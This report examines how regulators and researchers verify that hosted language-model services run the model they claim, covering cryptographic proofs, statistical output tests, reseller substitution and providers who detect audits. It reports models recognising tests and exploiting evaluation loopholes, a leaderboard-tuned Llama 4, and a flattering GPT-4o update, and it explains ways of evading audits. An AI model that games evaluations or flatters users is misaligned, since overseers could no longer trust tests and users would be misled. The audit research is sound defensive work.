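Allowing for rounding differences also makes cheating harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest results from several types of chip, the range of normal behaviour for one Qwen3 model became so wide that their standard score did not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or a simulated bug that picked randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Either using the same chips and software as the provider or giving more weight to rare large differences solved the problem. A regulator would therefore want to know exactly what hardware the provider uses, and might have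 to buy some of it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* looked for the smallest deliberate change to a model's intermediate values that would alter its output. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI services, many such changes were about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so no threshold could separate the two reliably. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were thousands of times smaller and the changes could be told apart from them. The paper treats 32 bits as the minimum for checking answers, which would be expensive for a service that normally uses 16 or fewer. It also notes that finding such a change takes a lot of calculation, which a provider would have to do while the user waited.

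### Who can hold the weights

Anyone with enough hardware can recheck an open-weight model's computation. For a closed model, the provider could run the check itself, which helps it find its own bugs but proves little to anyone else. It could also give a copy of the model to an auditor or regulator, who would then have to guard it against theft. Or it could run the check inside an enclave, as in AFTUNE.

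Whoever rechecks the computation also needs its inputs. For the pharmacy's chatbot, these are the system prompt, the leaflets it retrieved, the sampling settings, the seed and the patient's question. Real conversations about medicines are sensitive, so patients may have to consent before an inspector sees them. Test questions avoid this problem, but the provider might recognise them.

### How many answers to recheck

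Suppose a share c of a service's answers is wrong, in the sense that the declared model and settings did not produce them, and an inspector rechecks a random share k. Each answer has a probability ck of being both wrong and rechecked. If the recheck always recognises a wrong answer, the chance of catching at least one among N answers is

1 − (1 − ck)^N.

The table gives this chance when the inspector rechecks 1% of answers. The first row assumes that a quarter of the pharmacy's questions arrive at night and a third of those go to the cheaper model. The second row uses the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic initially misrouted in 2025.

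| Share of answers that are wrong | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers | 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 57% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Rechecking is very good at catching routine cost-cutting on a busy service, but bad at catching a provider that alters one answer in 10,000. The inspector must choose which answers to recheck after the provider has handed over its records; otherwise the provider could make sure those answers were right. If a recheck detects a wrong answer only with probability d, ckd replaces ck in the formula.

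False accusations are a bigger problem than the table shows. In the second row with 100,000 answers, the inspector rechecks 1,000, of which about eight are wrong. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it will flag about ten of the others, so more than half of the flagged answers will be honest. An inspector should treat a flag as a reason to recheck the answer on matching hardware, and should accuse the provider only if flags keep appearing more often than they would for an honest service. Whole-number arithmetic removes this problem because an honest answer will match exactly.

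### Prompts, filters and the identity of the committed weights

Existing zero-knowledge systems prove only the model's calculation for a single answer, and Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves the rest of the service unproved. A provider could run the right model but invent the results of a web search that the model relies on. It could also use a filter to replace the model's answer afterwards, although a user who checked the proof against the text they received would notice. If the provider adds a system prompt, the proof has to cover that prompt too, and somebody has to confirm that the prompt is permitted. Neither proof nor repetition would detect the pharmacy's private patch, because it doesn't affect the answers.

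A proof also shows only that an answer came from the committed weights, whatever they are. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier first checks the commitment against the model's announced identity, which assumes that someone trustworthy has linked the two. *Seal, Then Sample* cites research on a "Hollow-LLM attack", in which a provider commits to weights that require almost no computation, so its proofs would be valid even though the model would be of little use to customers.

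With open weights, anyone can repeat the conversion to whole numbers, compute Sable's commitment and compare it with the published one. With closed weights, an auditor has to do this during the audit, or watch the provider do it, and then sign a statement that the commitment was computed from the weights the auditor examined. FlashProve's commitment includes secret random values to hide the weights, so the auditor would presumably need those values too.

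## Testing from outside whether the claimed model is being served

Hardware reports, proofs and rechecks all need something from the provider, such as special software, records or weights. A regulator that is given none of these can still send the service questions and study the answers, as any customer can. If it has a trusted copy of the claimed model, it can test whether the service's answers and the copy's answers could have come from the same source.

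Black-box tests of this kind cost little to run and have found real discrepancies. But they can flag an honest provider that changed a setting and miss a dishonest one that serves a different model for only some requests.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Comparing answers one by one doesn't work, because the same model gives different answers on different runs, and rounding can cause this even when random sampling is off. Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling and sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small open-weight models. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

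The inspector therefore compares many answers at once. A typical test sends 25 prompts to the service ten times each, and does the same with the reference copy at the same sampling settings. It then measures the distance between the two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, this is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, plus the average similarity between two answers from the service, minus twice the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. In symbols,

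MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference P, y and y′ are answers from the service Q, k measures the similarity of two answers, and E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If P and Q are the same, the three terms cancel.

Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question, and k is 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't. The reference outputs yes 90% of the time and the service 70%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.82, two service answers with probability 0.58, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

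With a limited number of answers, the estimated distance will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest service. To find out how large it could be by chance, the inspector pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and measures the distance again. After 999 shuffles, the inspector counts how many gave a distance at least as large as the original one. If nine did, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. An honest service that uses the same settings as the reference would produce a p-value that low in only about one in 100 tests.

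### Eleven of 31 Llama services

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) applied this test to companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models. For k, they counted the positions where two answers have the same character or token. In trials with known alterations (lower precision, or a watermark that makes a model's text traceable), this version detected a median of 77.4% of them with an average of ten answers per prompt. It also detected when a model had been lightly retrained only on computer code, by comparing continuations of Wikipedia articles.

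In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They counted a service as deviating only if it differed from the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision, so a host would not fail just for using the common 16-bit format. They ran each test ten times and counted a service as failing only if at least half of the runs failed. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents.

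Eleven of the 31 services deviated: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. None of the services from Azure, Deepinfra, Together or Anyscale deviated. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that no company saw the results before publication.

These companies were openly hosting models that anyone may host, and the test doesn't show that any of them cheated. A host might have used lower precision, applied the sampling settings incorrectly or added a watermark. Only two of the nine disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Still, some deviations were large enough that a customer would want to know about them, whatever the cause. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

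### Differences too small to detect

How much a test can detect depends on what the provider has changed. Gao and colleagues compared text from Llama 3.1 8B with text from several alternatives, allowing a 5% false accusation rate.

| What the service really ran | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reduced to 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
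| Llama 3.1 70B, the larger version | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reduced to 8 bits | 7% |

The last figure is barely better than chance, since the test would flag 5% of honest services anyway.

Cai and colleagues were more pessimistic. They trained classifiers to distinguish an original model's text from that of its 8-bit version, using 10,000 examples from each. For four models and two 8-bit formats, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% on text from different models and about 80% on text from larger and smaller models of one series. The classifiers could recognise a model's style, but the 8-bit versions wrote in the same style as the originals.

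When 8-bit copies were substituted for smaller models, the MMD test usually detected about 5% of the substitutions, the same as its false accusation rate, and never more than 20%. Scores on standard exams didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of one set of questions correctly and its 8-bit version 77.8%, a gap an inspector could easily attribute to a different temperature setting.

The first version of the paper described token probabilities as a much stronger signal than text, but the abstract of a later version describes them less favorably. Even in the first version, tests showed that the same weights produced slightly different probabilities on different chips and software.

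Lowering a model's precision is one of the easiest ways for a provider to save money. A regulator might reasonably ignore an 8-bit copy that gives almost the same answers, but the pharmacy's customers could still be affected if the few answers that change are about doses.

### Unauthorised resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines shadow APIs, which are services that resell access to closed models without permission. They sell access in places where the developer doesn't, use their own accounts with the developer, and don't document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of these services, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who didn't disclose verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

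Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 services in all. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a few carefully chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven services (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's.

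False alarms alone can't explain that many failures. When the researchers ran the tool on services they had set up, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average. Lu and colleagues later measured a false alarm rate of 14.6% for the same tool with default settings, but even that would produce only three or four failures.

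It is less certain which models were substituted. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But both services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model of that size could hardly do. They may have been running another capable model not covered by the tool. At the third reseller, "GPT-5-mini" looked like the larger GPT-5, which would be an odd substitution for a reseller trying to save money.

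Passing the fingerprint test didn't guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The paper suggests the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

These figures don't show whether OpenAI or Google substitutes models in its own service, because the study used the developers' own services as the reference. They also don't describe the other 14 resellers, since the researchers chose the three partly for their popularity and range of models.

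### Gateways and documented hosts

Gateways, many of them ordinary commercial services, sell access to many developers' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. To check which model was answering, they asked mathematics, science, news and geography questions in a fixed format, and trained a classifier on features of the answers, such as the number of reasoning steps and where the final answer appeared. They reported undisclosed model substitutions, charges that differed from the published prices, and large differences in how stable the response times were.

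Their most useful addition is a 25-turn memory test. The user states a preference, talks about something else, changes the preference, talks about something else again, and finally asks the model to repeat it. Models served through some gateways did worse than they should have. A gateway can cause this by deleting the early part of a long conversation to save money, even if it sends the rest to the right model. If a patient mentioned an allergy at the start, the model would never receive it, and a test that sends only single questions would not detect the problem.

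*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that uses prompts for random digits, coin flips or short random strings. These prompts have no correct answer, so the responses clearly show a model's tendencies. The researchers sent requests for one open-weight model to specific hosts through OpenRouter, a platform that discloses where it sends requests, and compared the hosts in pairs. IRIS distinguished the hosts in 14 of 15 pairs.

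The researchers attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the low-level software that runs the model. These hosts weren't disguised resellers, and it is implausible that nearly all of them were cheating. A sufficiently sensitive test will find a difference between almost any two services, so a regulator has to decide in advance which differences matter.

### Why honest changes look like substitution

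Lu and colleagues designed CertClaim, published in November 2026, to deal with this problem. They studied coding agents, which read, edit and run code for programmers. An agent's provider can change its system prompt, sampling settings or reasoning mode without changing the model, but earlier tests compare the service with the model in a single reference configuration. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from ten families, also defines a false positive as flagging the claimed model in its reference configuration, and assesses changed settings separately.

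Lu and colleagues served the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B without substitution in nine configurations and audited it with six existing methods. Every method wrongly reported a substitution in at least one configuration. Three of them, including IRIS and the test by Gao and colleagues, did so in every audit when the reasoning mode was off, although IRIS's designers say they don't regard a change of reasoning effort as substitution.

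Poor evidence might have explained the six methods' results, so Lu and colleagues applied both kinds of comparison to their own evidence. When they compared the service with the default configuration alone, they made false accusations in 68.6% of honest audits. When they allowed for all nine authorised configurations, the rate fell to 1.4%. For the other seven models they studied, the rate fell from a range of 5.6–86.8% to 0–7.1%.

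Collecting more data increases false accusations, because a service with reasoning switched off behaves differently from one with reasoning on, and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect. On the open-weight models, the average false accusation rate against the default configuration rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the researchers quadrupled the amount of testing. Loosening the test doesn't solve the problem either, because a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest configuration caught only 26.3% of substitutions.

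### How CertClaim works

1. The auditor lists the authorised configurations. Lu and colleagues used six to nine for each model, based on public information such as the developer's recommended settings, the available reasoning modes, common system prompts and official low-precision versions.
2. The auditor runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each configuration and records how it behaves.
3. The auditor gives similar tasks to the service, using its own agent software. One batch consists of three tasks, each run in two variants. The auditor also sends some separate questions that reveal more about the weights.
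4. For each configuration, a shuffling test like the one above gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the service is the genuine model in that configuration.
5. The auditor accuses the provider only if the test rejects every configuration.

The evidence includes the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, the number of calls it makes, and its answers to the separate questions. A single configuration of the genuine model has to account for all of it. Otherwise a 4-bit copy could pass because its coding behaviour resembles the genuine model with one system prompt, while its answers resemble the genuine model with reasoning switched off. When each kind of evidence could be matched to a different configuration, the test caught 66.7% of 4-bit copies of Qwen3.5-27B that ran in an authorised configuration. Requiring one configuration to match all the evidence raised this to 100%.

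They tested eight claimed models, three with open weights (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral Small) and five without (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5). Combining these models with different tasks and agent software gave 18 settings and about 37,000 runs. The table gives the probability that a test ranks a substituted service as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

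| What the service ran instead | CertClaim | Best of the six earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Another model from the same developer | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| The claimed model after further training | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| A copy at 4 or 6 bits | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| A blend of the claimed model and a close relative | 0.877 | 0.728 |

CertClaim detected an average of 97% of substitutions at a false accusation rate of 1%. At its normal threshold, its false accusation rate was compatible with the 5% target in all 18 settings, although the measured rate was sometimes slightly higher. The earlier methods met that target in at most 12 settings, but the test was harder than the task they were designed for because they had to cope with changes of configuration.

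Devstral gave the worst results, 0.92 to 0.93 on the main set of tasks. Most of the misses were blends in which 10% or 25% of the weights' values came from the previous version of Devstral. All the methods failed on these. The paper proves that no test with a guaranteed false accusation rate can reliably detect a substitute that behaves almost exactly like an authorised configuration on the tasks in the audit.

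This also means that every configuration on the list gives a dishonest provider another way to avoid detection. Lu and colleagues wrote the lists themselves, but a regulator would more likely ask the provider for one, perhaps as part of a signed manifest, and the provider would have reason to make it long. The regulator should accept a configuration only if an auditor has examined the model's behaviour in it. Otherwise a provider could list a prompt that nobody has tested, use it, and still pass the test.

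### Substituting only some requests

A provider can save money by sending only a share s of its requests to a cheaper model. The service's answers are then a mixture,

M = (1 − s)P + sQ,

where P is the claimed model and Q the substitute. The average answer moves only a fraction s of the way from P to Q. MMD is a squared distance, so

MMD(P, M) = s² × MMD(P, Q).

In the yes-or-no example, P says yes 90% of the time and Q 70%, and the distance between them is 0.08. If the provider uses Q instead of P for 10% of requests, the service says yes 88% of the time. Its distance from P is then 0.0008, a hundredth of the distance between P and Q.

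When the two distributions are this close, the random error in the estimated distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. Detecting a signal a hundred times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many answers from both the service and the reference copy. A test that needed 250 answers from each would need 25,000, and its cost would rise from $1 to about $100. That is still cheap for a regulator, but the provider could easily notice a customer who suddenly asks for 25,000 continuations of Wikipedia articles.

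Cai and colleagues saw this effect with larger models, for which the MMD test had worked better. When they replaced 20% of the answers with answers from the 8-bit version, the test detected the change only about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider. By the formula, the signal was 4% of its full strength.

An inspector who knows when substitution happens can detect it with far fewer answers. If the pharmacy chain sends a third of its night-time questions to a cheaper model, it substitutes 8.3% of all requests. Compared with a test for full substitution, a test spread evenly over the day then needs about 144 times as many answers, and a test run only at night needs nine times as many. An inspector who doesn't know the schedule can test different hours, regions and types of account separately, with a stricter threshold for each test because running more tests raises the chance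 of a false alarm.

The factor of 100 doesn't apply to every test. Some substitutes give answers that the claimed model almost never gives, and a single one of these can be strong evidence. If the substitute gives such an answer with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in m requests is

1 − (1 − sq)^m,

so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/s instead of 1/s². With q at 50%, the inspector needs five requests for a 95% chance of catching full substitution, and about 60 if the provider substitutes 10%. But the claimed model must give such answers less than about once in 1,200 requests, or the inspector will accuse too many honest providers.

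*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that many pairs of commercial models come close to this favourable case. For a typical pair, IRIS needed roughly 8 requests to distinguish honest from diluted service when the substituted share was 40%, and 64 when it was 5%. In a more realistic test with a fixed false accusation threshold, it used 80 requests and caught 85% of services with a substituted share of 30%, while accusing 1.7% of honest ones. This result covers 218 of 272 pairs of models. Many of the other 54 were close relatives, which IRIS could barely distinguish, and a provider that wanted to avoid detection would probably choose a close relative.

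CertClaim also did fairly well, because most of the substitutes behaved so differently from the claimed model that even a weakened signal was detectable. Depending on the model, it caught 88% to 100% of services that used a substitute for half of their traffic and 71% to 100% of those that did so for about a quarter. With four times as much testing, it caught all of the first group and at least 87% of the second.

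### Closed models lack an independent reference copy

For a closed model, the only public source of genuine answers is the developer's own service. Comparing against those answers is enough to check a reseller, which promises access to that same service. But it can't show whether the developer is running the version an auditor approved, because the inspector would be comparing the developer's service with itself.

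Even for resellers, the test's reliability depends on how the tester reaches the reference model. Lu and colleagues reached their five closed models through a commercial gateway, so their results for those models assume that the gateway supplied the right ones.

An inspector can compare the current answers from a developer's service with its past answers. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a way for users to notice unannounced changes. The comparison can show that a service has changed since last month, but not whether last month's version was the audited one.

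The audit could provide a better reference. While the auditor has access to the model, it could record thousands of answers in each permitted configuration and keep them secret. It could later send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers, without holding the weights. The second level of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues relies on a statistical signature of this kind. The auditor would have to watch the recording closely, since a developer could substitute a different model then too. It would also need a new set of answers for each announced update.

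*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a secret mark in the short summaries of the model's reasoning that some services show users alongside the answer. With the developer's cooperation, the auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. To check the public service later, the auditor counts those words in a summary and compares the total with the number expected from the claimed model. The add-on leaves the answers almost unchanged.

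This reliably distinguished models of different families and sizes in the researchers' tests. But the mark is only in the summary, so a provider that used the right model to write summaries and a cheaper one to write answers would pass. The method also works only if the provider cannot copy the add-on or the secret words. It suits a developer that agrees to an audit and might later be tempted to cut costs.

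### What a regulator may conclude

A positive result means that, in the configurations the inspector tried, the service's answers differ from the reference's by more than chance would explain. The cause could be a different model, lower precision, a hidden prompt, a software fault or a legitimate setting that the inspector did not try.

False accusations add up when a regulator tests many services. *Real Money, Fake Models* reports controlled trials in which Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. Suppose a regulator uses the test on 200 services, of which ten are substituting models. It would flag about eight of those ten and about nine of the 190 honest services, so more than half of the accusations would be false. Testing the flagged services again with new questions would remove nearly all the errors due to chance, but an honest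 service that failed because of its settings would fail again.

After a positive result, the regulator should therefore ask the provider for its configuration on the test dates and repeat the comparison with those settings. If the difference disappears, the settings explain the result, though the provider may still have to justify a configuration it never declared. If the difference remains, the regulator has good grounds for a formal demand for information or an inspection. The result alone would rarely justify a fine for deception, since it doesn't show intent. The regulator might still act on the poor performance itself if, for instance, a service sold for medical use scored 37% on questions that the claimed model answers correctly 84% of the time.

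A negative result is harder to use, because it means only that the inspector found no difference with those questions, from those accounts, at that time. How much this rules out depends on what the test could have detected, so a regulator that publishes a pass should publish the detection rates with it. For example, if the pharmacy chain claimed to run Llama 3.1 8B and its service passed Gao and colleagues' test, the regulator could be fairly sure that the chain wasn't running a 4-bit copy for everyone. It would have learned almost nothing about whether the chain was running an 8-bit copy, or using a cheaper model to answer a few requests at night.

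A pass is even weaker evidence when the provider expects the test. The provider may recognise the inspector's questions and send them to the claimed model, or deliberately train a cheaper model to imitate the claimed one on such tests. Small, targeted changes to the weights can also go undetected even when the provider isn't trying to evade the test. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician behaved almost exactly like the originals in ordinary conversation, so they would probably have passed a comparison of ordinary answers.

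## When the service changes for the auditor or after the audit

An audit can be accurate when it is done and still misrepresent what the public uses, because the provider may treat the auditor's requests differently from everyone else's or change the service afterwards. The best-documented example of special treatment comes from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) results from emissions tests that follow a published procedure. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice that its supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met new American nitrogen oxide limits and still attracted enough buyers. The company instead used software to cheat the test.

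According to Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen's software detected whether a car was on a laboratory's rollers or on the road, and switched modes accordingly. The emissions controls worked fully only in the test mode. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. Manufacturers had to describe and justify every device that could weaken the emissions controls, so the regulators already had a legal right to know about the software, but Volkswagen concealed it.

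Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions without reading any software. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California, and took one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* notes that two of the cars were also tested on California's laboratory rollers, which let the engineers compare the same car in both settings. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results in May. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project's award was about $69,387, according to a presentation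 by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

The federal and Californian regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It disclosed a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and the EPA added screening for such software to its routine checks.

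An inspector of a hosted service can copy the basic method by asking the same questions once as an inspector and once as a customer. But the engineers had the car and the software inside it, while a provider can switch modes on its own servers and leave nothing behind for anyone to examine.

Meta did something milder with Japanese regulators, according to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025). The regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database, for scam advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100, and in the last four days none. Meta's spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because the company was also removing the advertisements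 from its platforms. That is a fair point about the advertisements it deleted, but the regulators could no longer learn much from their searches about scams that used other words.

### When the provider recognises the questions

Suppose an inspector sends the pharmacy's chatbot 60 questions, each with a 5% chance of exposing a fault. The chance of exposing it at least once is

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

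Now suppose the provider recognises four in five of the questions and has a faultless version answer them. Only 12 questions still test the public service, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%.

The inspector still has 60 answers and no way of knowing that 48 are worthless. Getting back to 95% would take about 300 questions if the provider still recognised four in five, but a larger batch would probably be easier to recognise. If the provider recognises every question, asking more doesn't help.

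A provider can recognize an audit from an announced date, well-known benchmark questions or a burst of similar requests from one account. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* points out that selective routing can make the rate of model substitution differ between audited traffic and ordinary users' traffic.

### What an auditor can and cannot prove

Researchers have studied this problem mostly for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans or removing posts. The usual test compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. The main results concern a provider's freedom to answer selectively, which chatbot providers also have, even though a chatbot's answers are more varied.

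Asking the service to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour but gives each of them a more acceptable reason. They proved that a provider can always do this for a single decision. It makes the discriminatory decision first, then constructs a second model that ignores skin colour but reaches the same decision about that person, and explains the second model. The explanation is consistent with everything the person can check, so contradictions appear only when people compare many decisions, for instance by sending applicants who differ only in skin colour. Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer is unlikely to come across a contradiction in practice.

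A provider can also answer an audit truthfully and switch models later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the provider must keep giving the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again. They prove that if the provider's models can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats choosing them at random. Random audits are still useful, but an auditor who can ask only a few questions can't make up for the small number by choosing them cleverly.

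An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can detect falsified ones more easily, as long as the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor has. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor's dataset must be private to give any protection. With a private dataset, the auditor can sometimes detect falsified answers because they tend to be less accurate, which can make the provider's accuracy suspiciously low.

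The protection was limited in the researchers' experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, where providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the audit to as many as 5,000 questions, the amount a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, where the model judged whether a person was smiling. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so falsified answers stood out. In the other three settings, the auditor could not fully separate falsified answers from the model's genuine mistakes.

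Small falsifications are especially hard to catch. If an auditor asks 200 questions about each of two groups, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider can hide a one-point difference by changing two answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the provider answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers with a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones it took, so the provider has to falsify answers throughout the set to hide a difference.

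The auditor also plants k check questions whose true answers it knows. If the provider falsifies a share f of all answers, and fails to recognise a check question with probability q, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qf)^k.

On criminal-risk records, a provider had to give 156 false answers to hide half the difference between racial groups under this method, compared with 39 in an ordinary audit. With 20 check questions, the chance of catching the provider rose from 37% to 60%. On social media posts in which one group was very small, even 50 check questions gave only a 3% chance of catching it. Retrieving an answer took between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on the size of the database.

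Cost is therefore no obstacle, but the provider still knows that the whole set belongs to an audit. A chatbot's provider could have the approved model answer all of it. To detect that, the auditor should get the true answers to the check questions from the public service, through an account that the provider can't connect to the audit.

### Making an audit look like ordinary use

Undercover accounts are the most direct countermeasure, and the EU's market surveillance rules seem to allow them. The accounts cost little. Most of the work is in writing questions that real customers might ask, since an account with an ordinary name and payment card will still stand out if it asks 60 textbook questions about doses in an afternoon. An inspector could spread the questions over 20 accounts and several weeks, but the service may change before the test is finished. The inspector also needs careful records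 of each exchange, because the provider is likely to dispute them.

Customers can instead donate conversations they have already had. The provider had no reason to treat those conversations differently, because nobody had selected them for an audit. The auditor can put the same questions to the audited version and compare the answers. Conversations about medicines are private, though, so donors have to consent and the regulator has to remove identifying details. Donors may not be typical customers, and they may edit what they send. The answers they received may also depend on earlier conversations that the service has stored, so the auditor would need those too.

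Unannounced tests stop a provider from preparing for a particular day. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, some of which the auditor checks. When the company knew the schedule, it reported the true figure in the checked rounds and added five percentage points in the others, so the auditor never saw a discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random exposed the company only when the auditor kept the schedule secret.

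If a provider misbehaves in three months of the year and an inspector secretly chooses four months to test, the chance that at least one test falls in a month of misbehaviour is about 75%, compared with zero if the provider knows the dates. But the law may not allow secrecy. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, and Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice of a remote viewing.

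A regulator with access to the provider's records can also compare how the service handled audit requests and ordinary ones. Suppose the pharmacy's router sends a third of night-time questions to the cheaper model. If it treated the inspector's 30 night-time questions the same way, the chance of all of them reaching the main model would be less than one in 100,000. This comparison needs only routing records, so nobody has to read patients' conversations. The provider writes those records and could falsify them, so the inspector should reveal which requests were part of the audit only after the provider has handed the records over. The inspector may also lose the records by having the provider switch off logging, as the Commission can.

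A model may also recognise a test without help from its provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Checking the weights would not reveal this, because the same weights would produce the behaviour seen in tests and in real use. Undercover questions and donated conversations help too, because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, but the model may still recognise an elaborate invented scenario as artificial.

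### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Sometimes evaluators see a version that the public never gets. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Its announcement, reproduced by Willison, included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The score was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one anyone could download.

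After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons on 8 April. It complained in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences. The version Meta entered wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the released version, and a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* shows that it came 32nd.

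Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena changed the rules afterwards. It was able to correct the ranking within days partly because the weights were public. With a closed model, it would have had to ask Meta for the other version.

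Auditors who examine a model before release run the same risk, because the developer may keep training it. A service can also change during a long study. Godinot and colleagues cite a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. If the hash of the released weights differs from that of the tested weights, the auditor should repeat at least some tests on the public service before anyone relies on the report.

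### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In the same month, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT without changing its name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all users on 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause this, including training that rewarded answers based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

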